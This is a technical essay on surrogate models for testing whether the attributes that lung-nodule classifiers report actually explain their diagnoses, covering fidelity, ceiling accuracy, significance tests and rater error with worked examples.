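# Surrogate explanation models and the Rashomon effect: what they can and cannot show about a neural network

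## The question and the lung-scan example it came from

A surrogate explanation model is a second, usually simpler model that researchers fit to a neural network's decisions to learn about how the network reaches them. Its only inputs are a short list of human-readable properties. If the surrogate can reproduce the decisions from those properties, they look like a good explanation, and if it can't, the explanation seems to be missing something. Researchers have fitted surrogates to neural networks since at least the 1990s. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, proposed using one to check the explanations that some lung cancer diagnosis networks output with their diagnoses.

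Suppose a network classifies a nodule, a small spot of tissue in the lung, as malignant from a CT scan and also outputs "poorly defined margin, non-solid texture". The practical question is whether those attributes produced the classification. The output alone can't settle this, because the network may have computed the attributes and the classification separately from the same image, in which case margin and texture had no part in the diagnosis. It is still natural to read them as the reason for it, since a radiologist might well suspect malignancy on the same grounds.

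The *main network* is the trained model whose decisions need explaining, here the one that reads the scan. The *explanatory attributes* are the human-readable properties offered as the explanation, such as margin and texture. A *surrogate* is a separate model that predicts from these attributes alone, without the image. It can predict either the true answer or the main network's output, mistakes included. *Accuracy* is how often a model's prediction matches the true answer, and *fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's prediction matches the main network's output. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes comparing a surrogate's outputs with the original model's as a common strategy.

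A surrogate with high fidelity to a network can still be less accurate than the network. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports experiments with linear surrogates on tasks where the answer is a number. The surrogates closely followed a network's outputs but predicted the true values worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

The last term is *mechanism*, which means the steps a network takes to compute its output, as distinct from the output itself. Elton, who worked on medical imaging at the US National Institutes of Health, illustrates the difference with networks he helped to train to find the L1 vertebra. A radiologist finds L1 by scanning down the spine to T12, the last vertebra with ribs attached, and taking the next one. The networks often found L1 too, but they were brittle, and Elton guessed that they did something more like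 looking for a bright object just above the kidneys. If he was right, they would agree with the radiologist on most scans but not on those of a patient with unusual anatomy.

### A network that reports attributes along with its verdict

The lung example goes back to *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2018). Shen and colleagues used LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT cases in which up to four radiologists marked each nodule and scored its appearance. They kept the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked and treated each radiologist's marking as a separate example. This gave them 4,252 examples from at most about 1,400 distinct nodules.

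Shen and colleagues used five attributes: calcification, margin, texture, sphericity, and subtlety (how hard the nodule is to see). The radiologists had scored these on five- or six-point scales. Shen and colleagues reduced each scale to two values, so that a margin is either sharp or poorly defined and a texture is either solid or non-solid. They left out spiculation (spikes on the nodule's edge) and lobulation because LIDC has known labelling errors for both. They acknowledge that these two, along with nodule size and location, are known to be more strongly associated with malignancy than the attributes they kept.

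The malignancy label also needs care because Shen and colleagues had no biopsy results. The "true answer" in their study is how suspicious the radiologists found the nodule, again reduced to two values. A network that scores well on this label agrees with the radiologists but may not detect cancer reliably. The same radiologists supplied the attribute scores, so the scores and the label may well correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the disease.

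The network takes a cube of the scan, 40 mm on a side, centred on the nodule. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the cube, turn it into a set of image features. Five branches, one per attribute, each convert these shared features into a two-valued attribute score. A sixth path leads to the diagnosis. Its first layer receives the activity of an intermediate layer in each attribute branch, but it also receives the shared image features directly, so information from the image can reach the diagnosis without passing through the attribute branches. The final attribute scores, such as the "sharp margin" that a radiologist reads, do not feed into the diagnosis or any other part of the network.

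Training doesn't force the two outputs into line either. It minimises a single sum over the $N$ training examples,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{5}\lambda_j L_{j,i} + L_{M,i}\right),$$

where $L_{j,i}$ is the error on attribute $j$ for example $i$, $\lambda_j$ is the weight of that attribute and $L_{M,i}$ is the error on malignancy. Each term compares one output with its own label. No term penalises a verdict that is out of step with the attribute scores.

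Shen and colleagues report their results mainly as AUC, the area under the ROC curve. A network of this kind gives every nodule a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a nodule counts as malignant. Lowering this cut-off catches more malignant nodules but also wrongly flags more benign ones. The ROC curve plots the share of malignant nodules caught against the share of benign ones wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen malignant nodule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

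The table gives the figures Shen and colleagues report. The last column, calculated from their label counts, is the accuracy of a rule that ignores the scan and always gives the more common label.

| Output | AUC | Accuracy | Always the common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignancy | 0.856 | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| Calcification | 0.930 | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Texture | 0.850 | 83.4% | 87.8% |
| Subtlety | 0.803 | 71.9% | 63.1% |
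| Margin | 0.776 | 72.5% | 61.4% |
| Sphericity | 0.568 | 55.2% | 54.2% |

The network predicts some attributes better than others. It predicts calcification well. For texture, its AUC is respectable, but its accuracy is lower than it would be if it always answered "solid", probably because the training gives extra weight to the rarer label. Its sphericity predictions are barely better than chance, so a report that a nodule is round is almost no evidence that it is, however much shape affects the diagnosis.

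### Whether the attributes reach the verdict

Shen and colleagues do treat the attributes as explanatory. For one malignant nodule the network reported a poorly defined margin, a hazy non-solid texture and a shape that was not round, and they write that this "partly explains" the malignant verdict. (The radiologists' label for the shape was the opposite.)

The paper also shows two nodules for which the network's attributes and diagnosis were not both right. The network correctly called the first benign but got four of its five attributes wrong (margin, texture, sphericity and subtlety). It got all five attributes right for the second but called it malignant, although it was labelled benign. Anyone who took the attributes as reasons would have read four false reasons for a correct diagnosis and five true reasons for a wrong one. These cases show that correct attributes don't guarantee a correct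 diagnosis, or vice versa. But two hand-picked cases can't show how often this happens, and they don't prove that the diagnosis ignores the attributes, since a network could use them and weigh them badly.

Shen and colleagues made a more informative comparison in the same study by training a second network without the attribute branches but otherwise identical. It reached an AUC of 0.847 and an accuracy of 83.4%, against 0.856 and 84.2% with the branches. The 2018 preprint called the difference in AUC statistically significant (p = 0.005). The journal version, *An interpretable deep hierarchical semantic convolutional neural network* (2019), reports the same figures but uses a different test, which finds no significant difference (p = 0.065). This change matters little. The network with branches did better in all four rounds of testing, but a sign test on four results can't produce a p-value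 below about 0.06 even when all four point the same way. Either way, the branches raise AUC by less than 0.01, so the image features are enough for nearly all of the diagnostic performance. The network with branches might still rely on them, even though it has little need to, because a network trained without an input can learn to make up for its absence.

The gap between the two outputs is much wider in another lung network. *Reducing Annotation Need in Self-Explanatory Models for Lung Nodule Diagnosis* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2022) compares published systems on LIDC, including one trained with attribute labels for only one example in six. That system reached 82.4% accuracy on malignancy, but its attribute predictions, taken together, were no better than random guesses. Lu and colleagues call this "the opposite of trustworthiness". Their own network predicts the attributes much more accurately,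 but its diagnosis layer also receives the extracted image features alongside the attribute predictions, so it has the same bypass.

In *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses*, LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci (2019) tried to close the bypass. Their X-Caps is a capsule network, in which groups of units output vectors instead of single numbers. It has one vector of 16 numbers for each of six attributes: subtlety, sphericity, margin, lobulation, spiculation and texture. The length of a vector gives the attribute's score, and the diagnosis comes only from the six vectors. X-Caps predicted malignancy with 86.39% accuracy. That figure isn't comparable with Shen's 84.2%, although the paper sets the two side by side. LaLonde and colleagues dropped the nodules with an average suspicion score of 3, and they counted a prediction on the five-point scale as correct if it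 came within one point.

This connection is much tighter than in Shen's network, but the diagnosis still isn't made from the attribute scores. The diagnosis layer gets all 16 numbers in each vector, while the reader gets only the vector's length, and two vectors of the same length can point in different directions. There is reason to expect the directions to carry extra information, since training requires the vectors to hold enough detail to redraw the nodule. When LaLonde and colleagues removed that requirement, malignancy accuracy fell to 80.30%, though the drop might come from the lost detail or simply from poorer training. Proto-Caps, a successor described in *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023), computes each attribute score from its vector with a separate layer and again passes the whole vectors on to the diagnosis.

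### Elton's objection and his proposal

Elton objected that nobody had shown that the attribute predictions of Shen's network and X-Caps were related to their diagnoses. He argued that this connection has to be demonstrated before people can trust the explanation, even if it may seem intuitive that two outputs of one network must be connected. He added that the networks don't show how much each attribute counted, and that unreported attributes might matter as much or more.

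Elton's description of the networks is imprecise in places. He says there are five visual attributes but lists six, which are the ones in X-Caps. Shen's five include calcification, which Elton doesn't list, and leave out lobulation and spiculation, which he does. He also describes the diagnosis and attribute branches as joined only near the base of the network. In Shen's network, however, the attribute branches feed into the diagnosis layer, and in X-Caps they are its only input. Elton doesn't mention LaLonde and colleagues' claim that the weights on the attribute vectors give each attribute's exact contribution to a diagnosis.

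So "no evidence" of any relation is too strong for X-Caps, but most of the objection still holds. A connection from an attribute branch to the diagnosis layer shows that information can pass along it, but not how much does or whether it is the information the label names. This is even less certain for Shen's network, which has a direct route from the image to the diagnosis. The problem has persisted. In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2025) write that researchers often don't sufficiently assess whether a model is right for the right reasons. They built a set of artificial nodule images in which a known rule turns attributes into the diagnosis, so a model's reasoning can be checked against a correct answer.

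Elton suggested two ways to test the relation. One requires access to the network's internals and uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity narrows down another. The test takes each unit in the layer where the attribute and diagnosis paths divide, multiplies the unit's mutual information with the diagnosis by its mutual information with a given attribute, and adds up the products. A high total means that the same units carry information about both. That would be evidence that the attribute and the diagnosis are computed from shared features, which is weaker than evidence that the attribute contributed to the diagnosis.

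The other suggestion is to train a separate model, the surrogate, to predict the diagnosis from the attributes, and compare it with the main network. Elton drew two conclusions about what this could show. One was that if the surrogate is less accurate than the main network, the main network must be using additional features. A radiologist would then know that the diagnosis depends on more than the printed attributes. Elton didn't specify whether "the diagnosis" meant the label or the network's own output, or whether the attributes were the radiologists' scores or the network's predictions of them.

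But the surrogate can't reveal much about the main network's mechanism, however well it predicts. Elton attributes this limit to the Rashomon effect, in which many models are about equally accurate on the same data but work differently. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect in 2001, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition: "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate.

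## How to run the test and what a shortfall proves

Elton doesn't specify what the surrogate in his test should predict, or whose version of the attributes it should predict from, so anyone running the test has to decide both first. They then fit the surrogate, score it and the main network on the same held-out cases, and check whether the main network is more accurate than any predictor could be from the attributes alone.

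### The true label or the network's output

A surrogate trained on the true label is trained without using the main network. In the lung example, it would learn from the nodules' attributes and malignancy labels, and it would be the same if the main network didn't exist. We can relate it to the network only by comparing their accuracies. A surrogate trained on the network's output describes the network's behaviour directly, and fidelity is the natural measure of its success.

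*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) reported results for both a decision tree (a series of simple tests on the inputs) trained on labels and one fitted to a network's outputs by a method called Trepan. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features and 303 examples, the network was 84.5% accurate and the conventional tree trained on the labels was 71.0% accurate. The Trepan tree was 81.8% accurate and agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases. The change of target may not explain all of the difference between the two trees, because Trepan can also make up new cases and query the network about them. The trees had the same 13 features as the network, so their lower accuracy can't be a sign that the network had extra information, and means only that they were not the best possible predictors from those features.

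Wherever the network makes a mistake, a surrogate can't match both the network (fidelity) and the truth (accuracy). If a network is right 84% of the time, a surrogate with perfect fidelity is also right 84% of the time, and a surrogate that is always right agrees with the network only 84% of the time. Following an earlier critique by Zhou, Bewley argues in *Am I Building a White Box Agent* that researchers should pursue only accuracy if they want to replace the network and only fidelity if they want to understand it. Bewley considers it a bad result if a surrogate meant for understanding is more accurate than the network, since this may hide the network's limitations.

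This is good advice, but the accuracy version of Elton's test serves a different purpose from Bewley's two aims, replacing the network and imitating it. Its label-trained surrogate estimates how much information the attributes contain about the answer, so accuracy is the right thing to optimise.

Training the surrogate on the network's outputs and then comparing its accuracy on the true answers with the network's is not a valid way to measure the shortfall. *Faithful to What?* reports an experiment on medical insurance costs that illustrates the problem. It measures accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. The linear surrogate matched the network's outputs closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Against the true costs, the surrogate scored 0.67 and the network 0.87. The gap between those two scores overstates the shortfall,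 because a linear model trained directly on the costs, with the same inputs, reached 0.78.

You can train both kinds of surrogate as long as you use each only for its own comparison. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) fits one model to a loan risk score and another to actual defaults. Both models use the same features and model class, so a difference between them is more likely to reflect a difference between the score and the real outcomes.

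### Radiologists' ratings or the network's own attributes

The test can use attributes from the radiologists who rated the nodules or from the network's attribute branches. With the radiologists' ratings, it tests whether the diagnosis depends on something they didn't record. With the network's outputs, it tests whether the attributes shown to the reader account for the diagnosis printed beside them. Elton was worried about explanations that networks output, so the second version is probably closer to what he wanted to know.

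| Attributes | Target: true label | Target: network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' ratings | Does the diagnosis carry information about malignancy that the ratings lack? | Do the ratings determine the diagnosis? |
| Network's attribute outputs | Does the diagnosis carry information about malignancy that the printed attributes lack? | Could a reader work out the diagnosis from the printed attributes? |

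The radiologists' ratings and the network's own outputs can give different test results for the same network. The network built by Shen and colleagues predicted sphericity poorly, but its diagnosis could still respond to how round a nodule is. In that case, the radiologists' sphericity ratings would help a surrogate predict the diagnosis, while the network's sphericity output would be nearly useless. The surrogate might then fall short only when it uses the network's outputs.

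The tester must also choose whether to give the surrogate the network's attribute outputs as scores or as words. A branch computes a graded score, and a cut-off turns it into "sharp" or "poorly defined". The score may hold information about the diagnosis that the word doesn't. If the aim is to find out what a reader could learn from the report, the surrogate should get only the words, as the reader does.

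The test should use cases that neither the network nor the surrogate has trained on. A network can memorise its training labels, and a memorised label would look like information that the attributes lack. LIDC contains several radiologists' markings of the same nodule, so all the markings of one nodule should go on the same side of the split, and a significance test shouldn't treat them as independent cases. A surrogate trained on the network's outputs should also learn from cases that are new to the network, since the network may behave differently on cases it has memorised.

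### Why a network above the ceiling has extra information

Let $A$ be the recorded attributes, $Y$ the true answer and $D$ the main network's output. If $D$ depends on the scan only through $A$, apart from noise unrelated to $Y$, then among nodules with the same attributes, $D$ is unrelated to which ones are malignant.

Take one combination of attributes, $a$. Say that a fraction $p$ of the nodules with this combination are malignant and that the network outputs "malignant" for a fraction $q$ of them. Since the two are unconnected, the network's chance of being right is

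$$P(D=Y\mid A=a)=qp+(1-q)(1-p)\le\max(p,\,1-p).$$

The middle expression is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, and a weighted average can't be larger than the larger of the two numbers. A rule that always gives the more common answer for this combination achieves exactly that larger number. Averaging over all combinations gives

$$P(D=Y)\le\sum_a P(A=a)\,\max_y P(Y=y\mid A=a).$$

The right-hand side is the *ceiling accuracy*, the best accuracy any predictor could reach from the recorded attributes alone. If the network's accuracy is higher than this ceiling, the supposition was false, and the network's output carries information about the answer that $A$ lacks. The argument does not depend on the network's architecture, and it also works with more than two possible answers.

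*Extra information* means anything in the input that affects the network's output and isn't contained in the recorded attributes. It might be a feature that nobody recorded, such as the nodule's size, or finer detail about a feature that was recorded. For example, Shen's two-valued margin score can't distinguish degrees of blur, so a network that responds to them has extra information even though margin was recorded. Elton's conclusion that the main network must be using "additional features" is therefore a bit too narrow. It also requires a surrogate that gets close to the ceiling, since a surrogate can fall short because it is a weak model or because the raters were inconsistent.

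The same conclusion has a compact form in terms of conditional mutual information:

$$I(D;Y\mid A)=\sum_a P(a)\sum_{d,y}P(d,y\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{P(d,y\mid a)}{P(d\mid a)\,P(y\mid a)}>0.$$

This is how much the network's output would narrow down the true answer, on average, for someone who already knew the attributes. It is zero exactly when $D$ and $Y$ are independent within every combination of attributes, the condition the proof assumed. Elton's other test also uses mutual information, but it doesn't hold the attributes fixed, so it can't separate what the diagnosis adds from what the attributes already contain.

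The fidelity version of the argument needs no labels and no significance test. A trained network is normally deterministic, so the same scan always produces the same output. If the output were a function of $A$, two nodules with identical attributes would always get the same output. A single pair with identical attributes and different outputs therefore proves that the output isn't a function of $A$. But the difference may have nothing to do with cancer, since grain in the image or a slightly off-centre crop could have caused it. Only the accuracy version shows that the extra information is relevant to the correct answer.

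A network will rarely pass the strict fidelity test, so it makes sense to measure how close it comes. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) starts from the requirement that if "contains a zebra" justifies classifying one picture as savannah, every picture with a zebra should get that classification. It then measures how nearly a network meets this requirement. *DISCRET* (2024), a paper on explaining estimates of treatment effects, uses a companion measure called consistency, which is the probability that cases with the same explanation get the same prediction.

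### A thousand nodules

Suppose a test set has 1,000 nodules, and radiologists have recorded whether each one has a poorly defined margin and whether its texture is non-solid. The surrogate is a lookup table that gives the more common label for each of the four combinations of these two attributes. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Margin and texture | Nodules | Malignant | Surrogate's answer | Surrogate right | Only network right | Only surrogate right |
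|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, solid | 400 | 40 | Benign | 360 | 20 | 15 |
| Sharp, non-solid | 250 | 75 | Benign | 175 | 40 | 20 |
| Poorly defined, solid | 150 | 90 | Malignant | 90 | 30 | 15 |
| Poorly defined, non-solid | 200 | 170 | Malignant | 170 | 15 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 375 | | 795 | 105 | 60 |

The surrogate is right on 795 nodules, so the ceiling accuracy is 79.5%. Always answering "benign" would give the right answer on 625. The network is right on 840, or 84.0%, so the shortfall in accuracy is 4.5 percentage points.

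To see whether this could be luck, it helps to look only at the nodules on which one model was right and the other wrong. Both are right on 735 and both are wrong on 100, and these cases don't favour either. The network alone is right on 105 and the surrogate alone on 60. McNemar's test, a standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same cases, gives

$$\frac{(105-60)^2}{105+60}=\frac{2025}{165}\approx 12.3.$$

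If the two were equally accurate, a value this large would turn up in roughly one test set in 2,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 7 points. An unpaired comparison, which treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of nodules, would give weaker evidence of a difference, with a p-value of about 0.009.

McNemar's test also suits the proof. The surrogate gives the more common label in each group, so the network gives the less common one whenever they disagree. If these disagreements had nothing to do with malignancy, the network would be right in at most half of them on average. It is right in 105 of the 165.

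The two models agree on the 735 nodules where both are right and the 100 where both are wrong, or 83.5% of all nodules. Fidelity therefore falls short by 16.5 points, much more than accuracy does. Retraining the surrogate on the network's outputs wouldn't reduce the fidelity shortfall, because in all four groups the network's more common output is also the more common label. Each group contains nodules with identical attributes but different outputs, so the two attributes alone don't determine the network's output. On the consistency measure, two nodules from the same group get the same output about 74% of the time.

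The conditional mutual information is about 0.11 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Someone who knows the two attributes has 0.68 bits of uncertainty left about whether a nodule is malignant, and the network's output would remove about a sixth of that. Chance patterns in a finite sample push these estimates above zero even when there is no real connection, so a small positive estimate on its own is weak evidence of one.

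AUC also has a ceiling. The best possible ranking from the attributes orders the four groups by their malignant share, which gives an AUC of 0.833 in this example. A network whose AUC is reliably higher has extra information, by essentially the same argument.

### Computing the ceiling from limited data

The table above is scored on the same 1,000 nodules that supply its answers. In each group it picks the label that was more common in this sample, so its accuracy tends to come out higher than the true ceiling. Suppose a group has three nodules, each with a 50% chance of being malignant. No predictor can do better than 50% on such nodules in the long run, but the majority label always fits at least two of the three, and on average it fits 75% of them.

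A ceiling that is too high makes the shortfall look smaller and extra information harder to detect, so a shortfall that still shows up is more convincing. If a deterministic network's output were a function of the recorded attributes, the network couldn't beat the hindsight table by even one case, because no rule that gives a single answer per group can. The significance test is meant to rule out noise that happened to line up with the labels.

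The hindsight problem is tiny with four large groups but can ruin the test with many small ones. Among the four, the group with the closest split has 90 malignant nodules out of 150. If its true malignant share is 60%, a fresh sample of that size would have a benign majority only about once in 200 times. Five yes/no attributes make 32 combinations, which a collection of 1,400 nodules could probably support, at least for the common ones. Six attributes on five-point scales make 15,625 combinations, so most nodules would be alone in their group, and a hindsight table would be almost 100% accurate however poorly the attributes predicted malignancy.

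In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) use a version without hindsight, called Table Lookup. They use it to estimate the best achievable predictions and see how much existing economic models could be improved. They split the data into ten parts, fill in the table from nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat until they have scored every part. This estimate tends to be too low, whereas the hindsight figure tends to be too high, because the table sometimes learns the wrong answer for a group and no rule fixed in advance can beat the true ceiling on average. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore limit the method to datasets that are large relative to the number of distinct feature combinations. It makes sense to compute both figures when running the surrogate test, since the true ceiling should lie between them, apart from sampling error. If the network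 beats even the hindsight figure by a clear margin, sparse data isn't the explanation.

A low ceiling can reflect the limits of the inputs rather than poor work. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), an earlier version of the same research, examined predictions of how people continue a sequence of coin flips that they are making up. Table lookup had an error of 0.2439, only 0.0061 better than the naive baseline. Existing theories looked nearly worthless compared with perfect prediction, but they achieved about 13–15% of the improvement that was possible from the earlier flips.

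### Extra information without higher accuracy

Beating the ceiling proves that a network has extra information, but a network can have extra information without beating it. In a modified version of the example, the network agrees with the surrogate everywhere except among the 400 nodules with sharp margins and solid texture. The surrogate calls all of these benign, while the network flags 100 as malignant, 30 of them correctly. Its accuracy is now 75.5%, four points below the ceiling, because it corrects 30 of the surrogate's errors but makes 70 new ones. Yet 30% of the flagged nodules are malignant, compared with 3% of the others in the group, even though all 400 have the same recorded attributes. A clinic might well prefer this network, since a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm.

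Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this situation in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, with human experts in place of the network. They wanted to know whether emergency doctors add anything to a standard risk score for patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The score uses nine inputs and is arguably more accurate than the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge, so comparing accuracy alone would suggest that the doctors have nothing to add.

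Their null hypothesis is the assumption from the proof above, that the outcome and the expert's prediction are independent given the recorded features. They pair patients whose features are the same or as close as possible. Then they swap the two predictions in each pair with probability one half and recompute the total error, repeating this many times. If the predictions contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the features, the real data should look like another shuffled version. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled versions with an error at least as low as the real one. The test clearly rejected independence for the doctors' decisions, so those decisions contained information about the outcome that the score lacked.

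The same procedure works for a network, with $D$ as the prediction and $A$ as the features. A swap changes the error only when the two nodules in a pair have different labels and different outputs. In the original 1,000-nodule example, pairing nodules at random within each group gives about 77 such pairs on average, and the network gets both nodules right in about 69 of them, compared with the half expected by chance. This is far stronger evidence than the 105 against 60 in McNemar's test, though it comes from the same predictions. For the less accurate network that flags 100 nodules, there are about 24 such pairs and the network gets about 22 right, so the test detects extra information that the accuracy comparison missed.

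The pairs match exactly with four groups, but they won't with detailed attributes. A network that uses only the attributes may then appear to have extra information because the paired nodules differ slightly in those attributes. Alur and colleagues give a bound on the resulting false-alarm rate, and the bound gets worse as the number of imperfect pairs grows. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) has since adapted the test for use outside medicine, to check whether college advisers' decisions predict students' later outcomes in ways that administrative data can't explain.

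### Grading the shortfall

A shortfall of 4.5 points could be large or small, depending on how much there was to explain. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, put it on a scale with their completeness score. In the terms used here it is

$$\eta=\frac{\text{ceiling accuracy}-a_r}{\text{network accuracy}-a_r},$$

where $a_r$ is the accuracy of random prediction. A score of 1 means that the attributes allow the same accuracy as the network.

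Yeh and colleagues apply this to concepts that an algorithm finds as directions in the activity of an intermediate layer of the network. Their surrogate is unusual because it converts the concept scores back into activity at that layer, which the rest of the network then uses to produce the answer. Their definition allows this conversion to be any function, so the best achievable accuracy is normally the ceiling accuracy. In their experiments, the conversion is a small network with 500 hidden units, so the accuracy may fall below that ceiling.

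The nodules' score depends on the choice of $a_r$. Yeh and colleagues say they subtract $a_r$ so that the scale starts at zero. Random prediction between two answers is right 50% of the time, but 50% is too low a baseline here, because a surrogate that ignores the attributes and always answers "benign" is right on 62.5% of nodules and would score 0.37. With 62.5% as the baseline, that surrogate scores zero, and the two attributes score $(79.5-62.5)/(84-62.5)\approx 0.79$ instead of $(79.5-50)/(84-50)\approx 0.87$. In Yeh's main illustration, 50% works because the two answers are equally common. Fudenberg and colleagues define a similar ratio for comparing a theory with the ceiling, and they ask for a naive rule suited to the problem. For unbalanced labels, the obvious choice is to always give the more common one.

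So the attributes allow about 79% of the network's improvement over constant guessing. This figure is not the share of the network's reasoning that the attributes capture. In the earlier illustration, a network takes $m$ independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be on or off, and outputs whether an odd number of them are on. Someone who knows all but one of the features can't predict the output better than a coin flip, so the completeness of those $m-1$ features is zero, although the network uses all of them. The score can also exceed 1. The network that was 75.5% accurate and still had extra information would get $17/13\approx 1.31$.

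The completeness score as defined also measures how well the concepts predict the correct label, not the network's output. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and concluded that the concepts were highly representative of the network. The network's accuracy was 0.9, so with a baseline of 0.5, predictions made from the concepts have an accuracy of about 0.89. Similar accuracy alone doesn't show that these predictions match the network's on the same reviews.

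Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replace the label with the network's output for this reason. They argue that whether a loan was eventually repaid is irrelevant to how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decisions. They also show that a single yes/no concept doesn't require training a surrogate, because counting the network's more common output in each group gives the main term of the score directly. The same count works for four groups, and for the nodules it gives the 83.5% from before. The network outputs "benign" for 625 of the 1,000 nodules, so the baseline is again 62.5%. Since the network matches its own output 100% of the time, the graded fidelity is $(83.5-62.5)/(100-62.5)=0.56$.

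That is well below 0.79, and both figures are correct. The 60 nodules that only the surrogate got right narrow the accuracy gap because they offset some of the 105 that only the network got right. When measuring fidelity, they count as additional disagreements. A single "completeness" figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which target and baseline it used.

### What a proven shortfall leaves open

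Even a shortfall that survives all these checks doesn't show what the extra information is. For the nodules, it could be size, location or a finer reading of the margin. It could also be some trace of the scanner, if one hospital uses a particular machine and also sees more cancer patients. Any of these could produce the same 4.5-point shortfall. A reasonable next step is to add a suspected feature to the attributes and recompute the ceiling. If recording the diameter raised the ceiling to 84%, size would become a plausible candidate, but so would anything that varies closely with size.

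The shortfall is also an average, so it doesn't show what determined the network's output for a particular patient. On 165 nodules the output differs from the network's usual output for nodules with the same attributes, so something other than those attributes must have affected it. For the other 835, we can't tell whether the extra information had no effect or pushed the network towards the answer that the attributes suggested anyway. A radiologist who reads "poorly defined margin, malignant" on one scan can't learn from the overall figure whether the margin was decisive there.

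The shortfall also doesn't show whether the extra information is a legitimate basis for a diagnosis. The network could be using nodule size, which is sound medical evidence, or the make of the scanner, which isn't. Either would raise its accuracy and make $I(D;Y\mid A)$ positive, as long as the held-out cases come from the same hospitals as the training data, where the scanner predicts malignancy as well as it did in training.

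## Shortfalls that have other causes

The proof compares the network with the best possible predictor from the attributes as recorded. In a real test, a shortfall can appear even if the network uses only the listed attributes, because raters make mistakes and the trained surrogate may not be the best possible predictor. Rating errors lower the ceiling. The network then does have extra information in the sense defined earlier, but only because it detects a listed attribute more accurately than the raters did. A weak or badly trained surrogate stays below the ceiling, and in that case the network may have no extra information.

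### Wrong ratings

Suppose a network uses one yes/no attribute, $S$, and ignores everything else in the scan. $S$ agrees with the true answer in 95% of cases, so the network is 95% accurate. Raters misrecord $S$ at random in 10% of cases, and the surrogate gets only their record. If both answers are equally common, the surrogate can't do better than to trust the record. It is right when $S$ is right and the rater recorded it correctly, and also when $S$ is wrong and the rater's mistake happens to cancel the error:

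$$0.95\times 0.90+0.05\times 0.10=0.86.$$

The shortfall in accuracy is nine points, twice as large as for the thousand nodules, and no other feature contributes to it. Elton's conclusion that the network must be using additional features would be false here. A significance test wouldn't expose the error, because the shortfall is real. In 1,000 such cases, the network alone would be right on about 95 and the surrogate alone on about 5, so McNemar's test would give overwhelming evidence of a difference in accuracy.

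More test cases make the problem worse. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between them. But when they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, ice cream sales seemed to predict deaths over and above the heat in 92% of simulated 120-day summers. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variation reflected the actual temperature. Even with a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually accept, and correlations of only 0.2, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 25% of the time with 30,000 cases.

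The false-alarm rate was usually highest for reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. Even a yes/no rating that is right 90% of the time falls in this range if both values are equally common, because its reliability is then 0.64.

A tester can check whether rating mistakes cause the shortfall by collecting repeated ratings. Two raters who each make independent mistakes in 10% of cases will agree in 82% of them, so the tester can calculate the error rate from how often they agree. The majority vote of three such raters is wrong in only 2.8% of cases, which raises the surrogate's score from 86% to 92.5%. Five raters raise it to 94.2%. The shortfall shrinks from 9 points to 2.5 and then to 0.8, whereas a shortfall caused by an unrecorded feature would level off well above zero.

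This only works if the raters' mistakes are independent. If a blood vessel beside the nodule makes the margin look blurred to everyone, the raters will agree and the majority will be wrong. Shen and colleagues averaged the scores of up to four radiologists per nodule, which probably removed some of the noise, but they list moderate variability between readers as a limitation. Rating errors that depend on the answer are a form of leakage, and they can hide a shortfall instead of causing one. For example, a radiologist who suspects cancer may be quicker to call a margin blurred.

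### Coarse ratings

A rating can be correct and still leave out detail that the network uses. In Shen and colleagues' two-valued version of the margin scale, scores of 1 to 3 count as "poorly defined" and scores of 4 or 5 as "sharp". The made-up example below has 200 nodules at each score. The surrogate gets the two-valued rating, while the network responds only to the full score.

| Margin score | Malignant, out of 200 | Recorded as | Surrogate right | Network right |
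|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | Poorly defined | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 160 | Poorly defined | 160 | 160 |
| 3 | 80 | Poorly defined | 80 | 120 |
| 4 | 40 | Sharp | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 20 | Sharp | 180 | 180 |
| All | 480 of 1,000 | | 760 | 800 |

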